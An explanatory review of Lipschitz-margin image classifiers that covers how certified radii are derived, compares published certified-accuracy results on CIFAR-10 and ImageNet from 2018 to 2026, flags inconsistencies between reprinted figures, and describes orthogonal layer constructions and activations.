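# Progress in certified accuracy of Lipschitz-margin classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 2018 to 2026

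## What certified accuracy measures and how a Lipschitz bound proves it

A Lipschitz-margin classifier is an image classifier whose scores cannot change faster than a known rate as the image changes. Given this rate, one run of the network on an image yields a distance within which no change to the image can alter the predicted class. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which this distance is at least a stated radius. Researchers compare such classifiers mainly by certified accuracy, most often on the photograph collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

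Certified accuracy exists as a measure because neural networks that recognise photographs well can fail on photographs altered too slightly for a person to notice. An alteration chosen to cause such a failure is an adversarial perturbation, and a procedure that searches for one is an attack. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on ten years of this work, describes these perturbations as worst cases that are easy to compute but rare among random disturbances of the same size. The standard defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on images that an attack has altered. This makes networks harder to fool but does not prove that they can withstand every attack, since the training attack only approximates the worst perturbation and someone may find a better attack later. In 2018, many defences turned out to be inadequate in this way soon after a major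 machine-learning conference accepted them. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) then set out the method that this line of research follows.

A certificate is a computation on the trained network that proves no perturbation below a given size changes the prediction, whatever attack is used. For networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, deciding whether some perturbation of a given size changes the prediction is NP-complete, so exact checking is impractical on large networks. Lipschitz methods instead give a conservative answer, which may understate the safe perturbation size but takes very little computation.

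### From a margin to a radius

The classifier turns an image x, a list of pixel values, into a vector F(x) with one score for each class, and it predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the highest score minus the runner-up. A large margin looks like confidence, but it is no evidence of robustness by itself, because the scores may swing wildly between neighbouring images. The missing quantity is the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which F can stretch the distance between two inputs. F is L-Lipschitz if every pair of images x and x′ satisfies

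‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

where ‖·‖ is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Tsuzuku and colleagues derived the certificate from this inequality in a few steps. Take a perturbation δ, the predicted class A and some rival class B. Let a be the change that δ causes in A's score, and b the change in B's. Both are entries of the vector F(x + δ) − F(x), whose length is at most L‖δ‖, so a² + b² ≤ L²‖δ‖². The lead of A over B shrinks fastest when A's score falls while B's rises, and the loss is then |a| + |b|. Under a fixed limit on a² + b², that sum is largest when the two changes are equal in size, each L‖δ‖/√2, which makes the loss √2 L‖δ‖. (A careless argument would let each score move by the full L‖δ‖ and arrive at 2L, but the two scores share one budget.) So the difference of two scores is (√2 L)-Lipschitz when the score vector is L-Lipschitz. Every rival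 trails A by at least the margin, and no rival can overtake A until √2 L‖δ‖ exceeds it:

certified radius = margin / (√2 L)

The argument also works for other ways of measuring distance. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, states the theorem for general p-norms. In Brau and colleagues' version, √2 becomes 2^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The Euclidean case is p = q = 2.

Suppose a network with L = 1 gives the correct class of an image a score of 0.62 and the runner-up 0.30. The margin is 0.32, and the certified radius is 0.32/1.414, or about 0.226. The usual test radii on CIFAR-10 are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, which are 0.141, 0.282 and 0.424. The image is therefore certified at 36/255 but not at 72/255. With L = 1, certification requires a margin of 0.200 at the smallest radius and 0.399 at the next. Failing at 72/255 means only that this argument cannot rule out a harmful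 perturbation of length 0.282, which may not exist. With L = 2, the same scores would give a radius of 0.113, and the image would not be certified at any of the three radii. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the radius unchanged, because the margin and L both grow tenfold.

If the last layer is linear, a somewhat tighter bound is available. With weight vectors w_A and w_B for the two classes, the difference of their scores has a Lipschitz constant of at most ‖w_A − w_B‖ times the constant of all the earlier layers. This is never worse than the √2 version when L is the product of the last layer's constant and the constant of the earlier layers. The certifier has to check every rival class, because the divisor differs between rivals and the runner-up does not always give the smallest certified radius. Tsuzuku and colleagues already used this form in their experiments. *Unlocking Deterministic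 Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) also used it, and was the first paper to report a deterministic certified accuracy on ImageNet.

### Why an ordinary network gets no useful certificate

Nearly every feed-forward network made of standard layers has some finite Lipschitz constant; attention layers are the main exception. The difficulty is to find it. Computing the exact constant of a general network is NP-hard, as Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, point out. An upper bound is easy, though. If one layer stretches distances by a factor of at most L₁ and the next by at most L₂, the two together stretch them by at most L₁ · L₂, and so on through the network:

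L ≤ L₁ · L₂ · … · L_k

The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, and that of ReLU is 1. A valid certificate needs only an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant L, since overestimating L just shrinks the certified radius. Underestimating L would inflate the radius and invalidate the proof.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants grows exponentially with depth when each constant is above 1. Twenty layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of about a million, so a margin of 10 certifies a radius of about 0.000007. The network's real constant is usually far smaller, because the bound assumes that the direction each layer stretches most always lines up with the direction the next layer stretches most.

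For a small convolutional network with ordinary training, Tsuzuku and colleagues calculated a product bound about 40 times the steepest slope they could find in the network. The median certified radius was 0.012, while an attack needed perturbations with a median length of 0.97. They then trained the same architecture to enlarge its margins relative to the bound. The factor of 40 fell to about 1.4, and the median certified radius rose to 1.02, slightly more than the median perturbation the attack had needed against the ordinary network.

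Training there both tightened the bound and changed the function. The second effect matters because even a perfect estimate of L would not give a steep network a large certified radius. Brau and colleagues illustrate this around a single CIFAR-10 image with two networks, a ResNet-56 (a 56-layer network without any Lipschitz constraint) and a classifier with L = 1. The ResNet-56 starts with a margin of 10.2 and loses all of it within a distance of about 0.07. That is an average loss of roughly 146 per unit of distance, so its Lipschitz constant must be above 100, and no correct certificate for this image could exceed about 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz network loses at most 1.41 per unit, so it has a certified radius of about 0.24 even though its margin is only 0.34 or so, a thirtieth of the other network's. These figures are for one image and are not averages, but for any image the certified radius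 depends only on the ratio of margin to slope.

The usual remedy is to build each layer with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, which keeps the product at most 1 at any depth, and then to train for large margins. This constraint can reduce ordinary accuracy. In the extreme case, a function that gives every image the same scores has a Lipschitz constant of zero, so no perturbation changes its output, but it can't distinguish between classes. Tsuzuku and colleagues describe their training as an interpolation between this constant function and the expressive but less smooth function that ordinary training produces. Any report of robustness therefore needs to include ordinary accuracy.

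### Clean accuracy, certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy at radius ε is the share that it classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. Hu and colleagues (2023) call this "verifiable robust accuracy" (VRA), and *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) calls it "certified robust accuracy" (CRA). A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct, so the image in the example above would add nothing to certified accuracy if the score of 0.62 belonged to the wrong class.

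Accuracy under attack is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after the strongest attack tried. Between this and certified accuracy lies the quantity everyone would like to know, true robust accuracy: the share of images that the network classifies correctly and that no perturbation of length up to ε can push into another class. For one network, one test set and one radius, the order is fixed:

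certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack ≤ clean accuracy

The first inequality holds because a valid certificate at ε rules out every harmful perturbation within ε, so each certified image is truly robust. The second holds because an attack can succeed only where a harmful perturbation exists, so no attack succeeds on a truly robust image. The last holds because an image that the network misclassifies without an attack still counts as an error under attack, so an attack cannot raise accuracy.

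In a hypothetical example, a network classifies 80 of 100 test images correctly and certifies 60 of those. An attack makes it misclassify 12 of the other 20. Accuracy under attack is 68%, so true robust accuracy is between 60% and 68%. Each of the eight undecided images may be robust but unproven, or vulnerable to a perturbation that the attack missed. A loose certificate and a weak attack both widen the interval.

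The ordering does not hold between different networks. One network's certified accuracy can exceed another's accuracy under attack, and an adversarially trained network can be very hard to fool while its certified accuracy is near zero, because nobody has a useful bound on its Lipschitz constant. For this reason, Brau and colleagues treat robustness and certifiability as logically independent. Their converse case is a linear classifier, which can be certified exactly by a formula but is still fragile if its margins are small. The first inequality also requires L to be a true upper bound. In practice, rounding errors or stopping an estimate early can make L too small.

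### CIFAR-10, ImageNet and the size of the radii

CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, such as ships and frogs, with 10,000 set aside for testing. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in all. The version of ImageNet that these papers use has 1,000 classes and over a million training photographs, and researchers test on its 50,000 validation images. Hu and colleagues (2023) fed their network ImageNet pictures at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values each.

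The radii are Euclidean distances over pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and the denominator 255 comes from the 255 steps between the darkest and brightest value in a standard image file. A perturbation of length 36/255 may put everything into one colour value and move it by 36 steps. It may instead move 1,296 values by one step each, since 36² = 1,296, and that is about two fifths of a CIFAR-10 image. The certificate covers both, along with every other way of spending the same length. Spread evenly over the whole image, the change per value is the length divided by the square root of the number of values:

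| Image | Radius | Even change per value, in steps of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 36/255 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 72/255 | 1.30 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 108/255 | 1.95 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 36/255 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 1 | 0.66 |

Measured by the change per value, a radius of 36/255 is about a seventh as large on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, so it is a much weaker requirement there. Radius 1 on ImageNet is the closer counterpart to 36/255 on CIFAR-10. The comparison depends on resolution, because halving the side of the image doubles the change per value at a fixed radius. According to Hu and colleagues (2026), who report both radii for ImageNet, 36/255 is customary for Lipschitz methods and 1 for randomized smoothing, so results from the two approaches are often not reported at the same radius. All these perturbations are small to the eye, but the unprotected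 ResNet-56 in the tutorial's example lost its whole margin within half of 36/255.

### Deterministic certificates and randomized smoothing

The certificate above is deterministic, so if L is a valid bound, the guarantee holds without exception. Randomized smoothing, the main alternative at ImageNet scale, adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, runs an arbitrary base network on each copy and returns the class with the most votes. The certified radius grows with the size of the majority and the strength of the noise. This certificate also relies on a Lipschitz bound, since Brau and colleagues show that the vote shares, after a suitable rescaling, cannot change faster than a rate set by the noise level alone. But the vote shares have to be estimated from samples, so the guarantee holds only with high probability, and the customary setting allows a false certificate about 0.1% of the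 time. According to Hu and colleagues (2023), smoothing needs 100,000 extra runs of the network per image, which is why papers on smoothing usually certify only about 500 ImageNet validation images. Their own Lipschitz network certified all 50,000 in less than a minute, though they acknowledge that smoothing had achieved higher reported certified accuracy on ImageNet at the same radius.

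## Published results on CIFAR-10 from 2018 to 2026

The earliest CIFAR-10 result that current papers still quote is from BCOP, a network by Li and colleagues (2019) that certified 58.3% of the test images at 36/255. Tsuzuku and colleagues published the certificate in 2018, and Lee, Lee and Park published a training method with a tighter bound in 2020, but neither paper has a row in any of the five main comparisons from 2023 to 2026.

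Most of the names in the table below stand for a way of keeping a layer's Lipschitz constant small. BCOP, Cayley, SOC and LOT are different constructions of orthogonal layers, which preserve the length of every input. AOL's layers come close to orthogonality without reaching it. GloRo, by Leino and colleagues (2021), leaves the layers free and penalises the network's computed bound during training, while Local-Lip uses a bound that holds only near the image in question. CPL, SLL and LiResNet consist of residual blocks, which add a learned change to their input. Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, extended LiResNet with large orthogonal layers and called the result CHORD LiResNet. BRONet combines another orthogonal layer with a new loss, and LipNeXt does without convolutions, the sliding filters on which all the others rely. (Kai Hu is first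 author of the LiResNet, CHORD LiResNet and LipNeXt papers, so the network names are the easier way to tell them apart.)

Researchers in this field copy most older table rows from one another's papers. The BCOP row below comes from the LiResNet paper by Hu and colleagues. The rows for GloRo, Local-Lip, Cayley, both plain versions of SOC, CPL and AOL come from *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Araujo, Havens and colleagues, 2023), which introduced SLL. The rows for LOT, SOC-20+CRC and SLL come from Lai and colleagues, the developers of BRONet, who also retrained CHORD LiResNet on real images. All other figures come from each network's own developers. Generated images are extra training pictures from a diffusion model, and a dash means these papers give no figure.

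| Year | Network | Training images | Parameters (millions) | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | BCOP | real | 2 | 75.1 | 58.3 | – | – |
| 2021 | GloRo | real | 2 or 8 | 77.0 | 58.4 or 60.0 | – | – |
| 2021 | Local-Lip | real | 2.3 | 77.4 | 60.7 | 39.0 | 20.4 |
| 2021 | Cayley Large | real | 21 | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| 2021 | SOC-20 | real | 27 | 78.0 | 62.7 | 46.0 | 30.3 |
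| 2022 | SOC-20, revised | real | 27 | 76.3 | 62.6 | 48.7 | 36.0 |
| 2022 | LOT-20 | real | 18 | 77.1 | 64.3 | 49.5 | 36.3 |
| 2022 | CPL XL | real | 236 | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 |
| 2022 | AOL Large | real | 136 | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| 2022 | SOC-20+CRC | real | 40 | 79.1 | 66.5 | 52.5 | 38.1 |
| 2023 | SLL X-Large, corrected | real | 236 | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| 2023 | LiResNet | real | 49 | 81.3 | 66.9 | – | – |
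| 2023 | CHORD LiResNet, 2025 re-run | real | 83 | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| 2025 | BRONet | real | 68 | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| 2026 | LipNeXt, smaller | real | 64 | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| 2026 | LipNeXt, larger | real | 256 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| 2023 | LiResNet | real + generated | 49 | 82.1 | 70.1 | – | – |
| 2023 | CHORD LiResNet | real + generated | 83 | 87.0 | 78.1 | 66.6 | 53.5 |
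| 2025 | BRONet | real + generated | 68 | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | real + generated | 256 | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | real + generated | 512 | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

### Progress at small and large radii

At a radius of 36/255, the best certified accuracy from training on real images alone rose from 58.3% in 2019 to 73.2% in 2026, or about two points a year. Progress at larger radii followed a different pattern. The next table shows the best certified accuracy from real images alone up to the end of each year, across all networks.

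| Up to | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 78.0 | 62.7 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| 2022 | 79.1 | 66.5 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| 2023 | 81.3 | 69.2 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| 2025 | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 49.0 |
| 2026 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 59.2 | 49.0 |

(The 69.2 is the CHORD LiResNet developers' own result on real images, for which they give no clean accuracy and no other radius.)

The record certified accuracy at radius 108/255 rose by 17 percentage points in 2022, and AOL Large has held it since. The nearest later results are 47.1% for SLL and 45.9% for the smaller LipNeXt. AOL also held the record at radius 72/255 until 2025, when BRONet passed it by less than a point.

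In the LipNeXt paper, Hu and colleagues acknowledge the exception but say that AOL has much lower clean accuracy and lower certified accuracy at the other radii. AOL's clean accuracy is 13.4 points below that of the larger LipNeXt, and its certified accuracy at 72/255 is 2.8 points below the best LipNeXt result. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the classifier is for. At 108/255, AOL certifies 68% of the images it classifies correctly, compared with 51% for the larger LipNeXt.

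Each row gives one network's certified accuracy at several radii, so it partly reflects the radius its developers were targeting. AOL's training loss contains an offset, and Araujo and colleagues found that varying it for SLL trades clean accuracy against robustness. Hu and colleagues made a similar trade with CHORD LiResNet. The version in the table has 87.0% clean accuracy, while another version with 68.1% clean accuracy has 35.1% certified accuracy at radius 1, more than twice 108/255. AOL Large has 23.7% certified accuracy at that radius. The comparison somewhat favors CHORD LiResNet, which was presumably trained with generated images there too, but it suggests that newer networks can do well at large radii when their developers aim for them.

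AOL's layers probably do not explain the record. The CHORD LiResNet developers tried seven kinds of layer in the last part of their network, keeping everything else fixed. The AOL version had the lowest certified accuracy at radius 108/255, at 50.0% compared with 53.5% for their own layer.

More parameters can lower certified accuracy at large radii. The larger LipNeXt scores 3.5 points higher than the smaller one in clean accuracy and 2.0 points higher in certified accuracy at 36/255, but 2.6 points lower at 108/255. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to robust overfitting, in which a network fits a small training set so closely that its robustness on new images suffers, and they add generated images to counter it. With generated images, every network that has a reported result at 108/255 exceeds AOL's 49.0. Among these networks, clean accuracy rose by 5.7 points from CHORD LiResNet in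 2023 to the largest LipNeXt in 2026, while certified accuracy rose by 3.6 points at 36/255 and by only 2.0 and 2.3 at the larger radii.

### Disagreements between reprinted figures

The literature gives four different certified accuracies for LiResNet at 36/255: 66.9%, 69.8%, 70.0% and 70.1%. In the introduction to the original paper, Hu and colleagues claim 70.1% for the network trained with generated images. The same network trained on real images reached 66.9%. The BRONet and LipNeXt papers list 69.8% under the name LiResNet, but that result is for CHORD LiResNet, a different network that Lai and colleagues re-trained without generated images. The CHORD LiResNet paper reprints the original 70.1% as 70.0%, a difference of ten test images, without stating a reason.

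Whether SLL holds the record depends on which of its published figures are used. Araujo and colleagues originally reported 65.8, 58.4 and 51.3 at the three radii, which would put SLL ahead of AOL at all of them. In October 2023 they added a notice that these results were inaccurate because of an implementation error, which Kai Hu had written to them about. The main table of the corrected version still contains the old figures, and the CHORD LiResNet paper of the same month repeats them. The BRONet and LipNeXt papers instead give 64.8, 55.7 and 47.1, which put SLL ahead of AOL only at 36/255, by less than a point.

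SOC-20 has two sets of results because a 2022 revision changed its activation and training loss. Araujo and colleagues list both. The CHORD LiResNet and LipNeXt papers report the 2022 results but cite the 2021 paper, so the 2021 network's certified accuracy at 108/255 appears 5.7 points higher than it was.

Comparison tables can also mislead by omitting earlier results. SOC-20+CRC reached 66.5% at 36/255 in 2022, but only one of the five comparisons, by Lai and colleagues, includes it. LiResNet's 66.9% on real images was 1.1 points above the best earlier result in its own paper's table, SLL's uncorrected 65.8%, but only 0.4 points above SOC-20+CRC.

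Two smaller conflicts remain unresolved. For GloRo, the LiResNet paper gives 60.0% certified accuracy and 2 million parameters, while Araujo and colleagues give 58.4% and 8 million. The CHORD LiResNet paper also gives 58.4%, so the two LiResNet papers disagree even though Klas Leino, who led the work on GloRo, is an author of both. All three papers report 77.0% clean accuracy. For CHORD LiResNet with generated images, Lai and colleagues report 66.1% and 53.1% at the two larger radii, while the developers reported 66.6% and 53.5%. BRONet's lead at 72/255 is therefore 1.3 points using Lai and colleagues' figure and 0.8 using the developers' figure.

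### Several changes between one row and the next

The table reports results for whole systems, so it doesn't show how much of the gains came from layers, losses or training images. For example, the SLL layer gives 64.8% at 36/255, after correction, in its developers' own network of 236 million parameters. Hu and colleagues measured 59.5%, before the correction, when they put SLL layers into the LiResNet architecture, and concluded that SLL's high score came mainly from its number of parameters. Lai and colleagues later got 76.8% with SLL in the convolutional part of CHORD LiResNet, trained with generated images and their own loss. These results for one kind of layer span 17 points, more than the whole gain on real images between 2019 and 2026.

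Parameter counts do not explain the order of the rows either. CPL XL, with 236 million parameters, and a small LiResNet, with 5 million, both certify 64.4% at 36/255, and their clean accuracies differ by 0.2 points. They also differ in the residual block, the loss and the way they control the Lipschitz constant, so this comparison cannot show which of these differences let the smaller model match the larger one.

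Training length varies too. Lai and colleagues describe the standard recipe for SOC networks as 200 passes through the training images. Araujo and colleagues trained SLL for 1,000 passes, and BRONet was trained for 800. The network in a row with a new layer may therefore also have had four or five times as much training.

Comparing BRONet with the smaller LipNeXt is fairer, since they have 68 and 64 million parameters and both were trained only on real images. LipNeXt's lead in certified accuracy grows with the radius, from 0.6 percentage points at 36/255 to 2.0 at 72/255 and 3.4 at 108/255. The headline gain at 36/255 was for a LipNeXt network four times as large. The comparison is still imperfect because the two models use different layers, activations and losses.

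### Sampling error, repeated runs and reproduction

Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is a proportion of 10,000 test images, and another 10,000 photographs of the same kind would give a slightly different proportion. If the true proportion is p and there are n images, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The binomial standard error for an accuracy of 78% on 10,000 test images is 0.41 percentage points. It is 0.5 points near 50%, where most results at a radius of 108/255 lie.

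With generated images, Lai and colleagues report 78.3% for BRONet at 36/255 and 78.1% for CHORD LiResNet, and they mark the 78.3% as the best result. The difference is 20 images, which is too few to show that BRONet is better at this radius. If the two networks had been tested on separate sets of images, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.6 points, three times the lead. They were tested on the same images, which removes some of the noise, because the difference then depends only on images that one network certifies and the other does not. With m such images, the standard error is about √m images, so a lead of 20 would reach two standard errors only if m were 100 or less, at most 1% of the test set. The published tables do not give m, but it is unlikely to be that small for networks with different layers and losses.

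Some of the differences are large enough to pass this test. The larger LipNeXt leads BRONet on real images by 2.6 points at 36/255, about four standard errors even without accounting for the shared test set. AOL's lead of 3.1 points over the smaller LipNeXt at 108/255 is just as reliable. LOT, CPL and AOL all score between 64.0 and 64.4 at 36/255, too close to rank.

The formula covers only the choice of test images. Retraining the same network from a different random start also changes the result, and some papers account for this more carefully than others. Araujo and colleagues average three training runs for SLL, and Lai and colleagues average three for their results on real images, including the re-run of CHORD LiResNet. The tables for LiResNet, CHORD LiResNet and LipNeXt give single numbers with no spread.

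None of these papers describes a validation split, a set of images held back for choosing settings, in its main text. Choosing settings on the test images favours those that happen to suit these images. For CHORD LiResNet the effect is probably small, since its chosen mix of real and generated images beat the next best by a full point. Some choices in LipNeXt rest on smaller differences. The default activation gives 73.2% at 36/255 and its nearest variant 72.9%, a gap that could be noise. Lai and colleagues chose the settings of their loss on a different, smaller architecture, so that choice at least didn't depend on BRONet's own results.

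Independent reproduction is rare in this series. The clearest case is the re-run of CHORD LiResNet, in which a group at National Taiwan University got 69.8% certified accuracy at 36/255 on real images. Its developers at Carnegie Mellon had reported 69.2%, a difference within the noise. The 2026 figures for LipNeXt come only from its developers, because all the other papers covered here are older. A second measurement would be most useful for the LipNeXt network with 512 million parameters, because doubling the size from 256 million raised clean accuracy by 4.5 points, to 92.7%.

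## Layers with a bounded norm, and errors in the bound

The layers named in the CIFAR-10 table differ mainly in how they keep their Lipschitz constant at or below 1. The simplest method divides the weight matrix by its spectral norm, which is its largest singular value and the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. After the division no vector can grow, but most vectors shrink, because the division also scales down directions that the matrix stretched less.

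The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) turns the vector (x, y) into (x + y, y). It stretches one direction by a factor of 1.618 and shrinks another to 0.618 of its length. Dividing the matrix by 1.618 turns these two singular values into 1 and 0.382. The resulting layer multiplies areas by their product, 0.382, and these area factors multiply exactly from layer to layer, even with rotations in between. Ten such layers therefore shrink every area to about 1/15,000 of its original size, so at least one direction must shrink by a factor of 123 or more.

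Suppose two images of different classes lie a distance of 5 apart along that direction. Their score vectors then lie at most 0.04 apart, but certification at 36/255 requires a margin of 0.2, so the network cannot correctly classify and certify both images. Rescaling the scores would not help. Backpropagation multiplies gradients by the transposed matrices, which have the same singular values, so the gradients that reach the early layers also shrink.

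An orthogonal matrix has only singular values of 1, so any number of orthogonal layers can be stacked without changing the length of the input. An early attempt to use this property, the Parseval networks of Cisse and colleagues (2017), added to the training loss a penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖², which is zero only when W is orthogonal. Brau and colleagues explain that only a few steps on this penalty are practical after each weight update, so the weights end up nearly orthogonal but without a strict bound.

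### Six constructions

Most later methods build the constraint into the layer. The optimizer adjusts an unconstrained matrix V, and a fixed formula turns V into a weight matrix W that satisfies the constraint. The table gives the formulas for ordinary matrices, mostly as Brau and colleagues list them, and the result when V is the example matrix above. A stands for V − Vᵀ, which is skew-symmetric (transposing it flips its sign).

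| Layer | Formula for W | Result for the example |
|---|---|---|
| BCOP | repeat V ← V(I + ½(I − VᵀV)) | rotation by 27° |
| LOT | V(VᵀV)^(−1/2) | rotation by 27° |
| Cayley | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ | rotation by 90° |
| SOC | I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + … | rotation by 57° |
| AOL | V D^(−1/2), with D diagonal | singular values 1 and 0.41 |
| BRO | I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, with V narrow | reflection, from the second column of V only |

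BCOP and LOT both approximate the orthogonal matrix closest to V. Each step of BCOP's iteration changes every singular value σ to 1.5σ − 0.5σ³, which pushes values between 0 and 1 towards 1. The matrix has to start with a spectral norm of at most 1, so the example must first be divided by 1.618. Its smaller singular value then goes from 0.382 to 0.545, 0.737, 0.905, 0.987 and 0.9997 in five steps. Brau and colleagues point out that gradient descent on the Parseval penalty, with a suitable step size, is exactly this iteration, so the penalty method amounts to the same projection stopped early. LOT uses a Newton iteration to compute the inverse square root in its formula.

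The Cayley transform needs one matrix inverse and no iteration. Transposing W swaps I − A and I + A, which gives the inverse of W, so W is orthogonal. SOC uses the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix, which is also orthogonal. The exponential is an infinite series, though, so a network must cut it short. In the example, stopping after A²/2 gives a matrix that stretches every vector by a factor of 1.118, and stopping after the term in A⁵ gives a factor of 1.0009. The error shrinks quickly with more terms, but the factor can still exceed 1.

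AOL rescales the columns of V instead of orthogonalising them. It computes VᵀV, takes the absolute values of its entries, sums each row and divides the corresponding column of V by the square root of that sum. This keeps the spectral norm at or below 1 for any V. In the example, it divides the columns by √2 and √3, which leaves the smaller singular value at 0.41, hardly better than the 0.38 from plain division. When the columns of V are at right angles, however, the result is exactly orthogonal, so training can move towards orthogonality where this lowers the loss.

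BRO uses a block reflector, which reverses every vector in the span of V's columns and leaves vectors perpendicular to that span unchanged. With the single column (1, 1), it turns (x, y) into (−y, −x). V must have fewer columns than rows, because a square invertible V would reverse every vector and give W = −I whatever its entries. One BRO layer can produce only reflections of this kind, so it can't produce a rotation by 27°, but two layers in succession can. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this limit but argue from their results that it doesn't hurt deep networks. The number of columns mattered little in their tests on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. When they raised it from an eighth to three quarters of the number of rows, certified accuracy at 36/255 stayed between 39.7% and 40.2%, while training time per pass more than doubled.

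### Convolutions in the Fourier domain

A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, over the image. It is a linear map, but its singular values are not those of the kernel, so orthogonalising the kernel does not make the convolution orthogonal. Written as a single matrix, a convolution on 64 channels of 32 by 32 values has 65,536 rows and as many columns, which is too large to orthogonalise at every training step.

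The Fourier transform solves this by describing each channel as a sum of wave patterns. If the kernel wraps around at the edges of the image, the convolution can rescale each pattern and mix it across channels, but it never turns one pattern into another. The large matrix then splits into 1,024 separate 64 by 64 matrices, one for each pattern. With the usual scaling, the transform preserves length, so the convolution is orthogonal exactly when every small matrix is unitary, the equivalent of orthogonal for complex numbers. For example, a one-channel filter that averages each pixel with its right-hand neighbour multiplies uniform brightness by 1 and alternating vertical stripes by 0. Its spectral norm is 1, but it is not orthogonal because it erases the stripes.

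Cayley, LOT and BRO apply their formulas to these small matrices. The resulting kernel is generally as large as the image, so the network multiplies in the Fourier domain, and every layer needs a transform and its inverse, even at test time. The convolution would also wrap around and mix opposite edges of the image. LOT and BRO therefore pad the image with zeros and usually crop the border afterwards. Cropping can slightly reduce a vector's length but never increase it, so the certificate remains valid.

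BCOP, SOC and AOL work on the kernel directly. BCOP composes a k × k kernel from 2k − 1 small orthogonal pieces. AOL computes its rescaling from the convolution of the kernel with itself and produces an ordinary kernel that the network can store. SOC repeatedly applies its skew-symmetric kernel to the image and adds up the terms of the series. It therefore has no finished kernel to store and repeats this work for every test image.

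Lai and colleagues count the multiplications for a batch of b images with c channels of size s × s. An ordinary convolution with a k × k kernel takes about b·s²·c²·k², and SOC takes t times as many for t terms. The Fourier methods take about b·s²·c² to process the images, plus s²·c³ to build the small matrices for Cayley, a fraction of that for BRO and 4t·s²·c³ for LOT with t Newton steps. With the ten steps that LOT's developers suggest, building LOT's matrices takes about 40 times as many multiplications as building Cayley's.

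Lai and colleagues also timed SOC, LOT and BRO layers in LipConvNet, a plain stack of orthogonal convolutions that much of this literature uses for comparisons. In the widest ten-layer version on CIFAR-100, a training pass took 5.7 times as long with LOT as with SOC, and 1.2 times as long with BRO as with SOC. In the narrowest version, BRO was slightly faster than SOC. At test time, SOC was the slowest of the three, taking almost eight times as long as BRO.

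### Activations and the last layer

An orthogonal layer preserves the length of its input, but the activation that follows may not. ReLU turns the vector (3, −4), which has length 5, into (3, 0), which has length 3. MaxMin takes the values in pairs and puts the larger one first, so (3, −4) and (−4, 3) both become (3, −4), and the length stays 5. During backpropagation, ReLU blocks gradients wherever it has set a value to zero, while MaxMin only changes their order.

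The loss from using ReLU is easy to calculate for a network that computes the absolute value |x|. Let the first layer map x to (x/√2, −x/√2), which preserves length. MaxMin sorts this into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and a last layer with spectral norm 1 takes the difference, divides it by √2 and returns |x|. If ReLU replaces MaxMin, it sets one of the two entries to zero, and no last layer with spectral norm 1 can return more than |x|/2 for both signs of x. This halves the network's slope, and thus its margin, under the same Lipschitz bound. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019) proved that no stack of norm-constrained ReLU layers can represent the absolute value without weakening the gradient. This limit does not apply to residual networks, according to a 2025 result that Brau and colleagues cite.

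Huang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, measured the difference on CIFAR-10 in 2021. Their method, Local-Lip in the CIFAR-10 table, starts from the fact that some neurons have a constant output for every perturbation within the radius. It deletes the matching rows and columns from the weight matrices before computing the norms, which gives a tighter bound for that image. Huang and colleagues also clip the activations at a learned threshold, so that more neurons become constant. They trained a network of six convolutions and two fully connected layers with each activation, and they list results for GloRo on the same architecture:

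| Method | Activation | Clean | Under attack | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo | ReLU | 70.7 | 63.8 | 49.3 |
| GloRo | MaxMin | 77.0 | 69.2 | 58.4 |
| Local-Lip | ReLU | 70.7 | 64.8 | 54.3 |
| Local-Lip | MaxMin | 77.4 | 70.4 | 60.7 |

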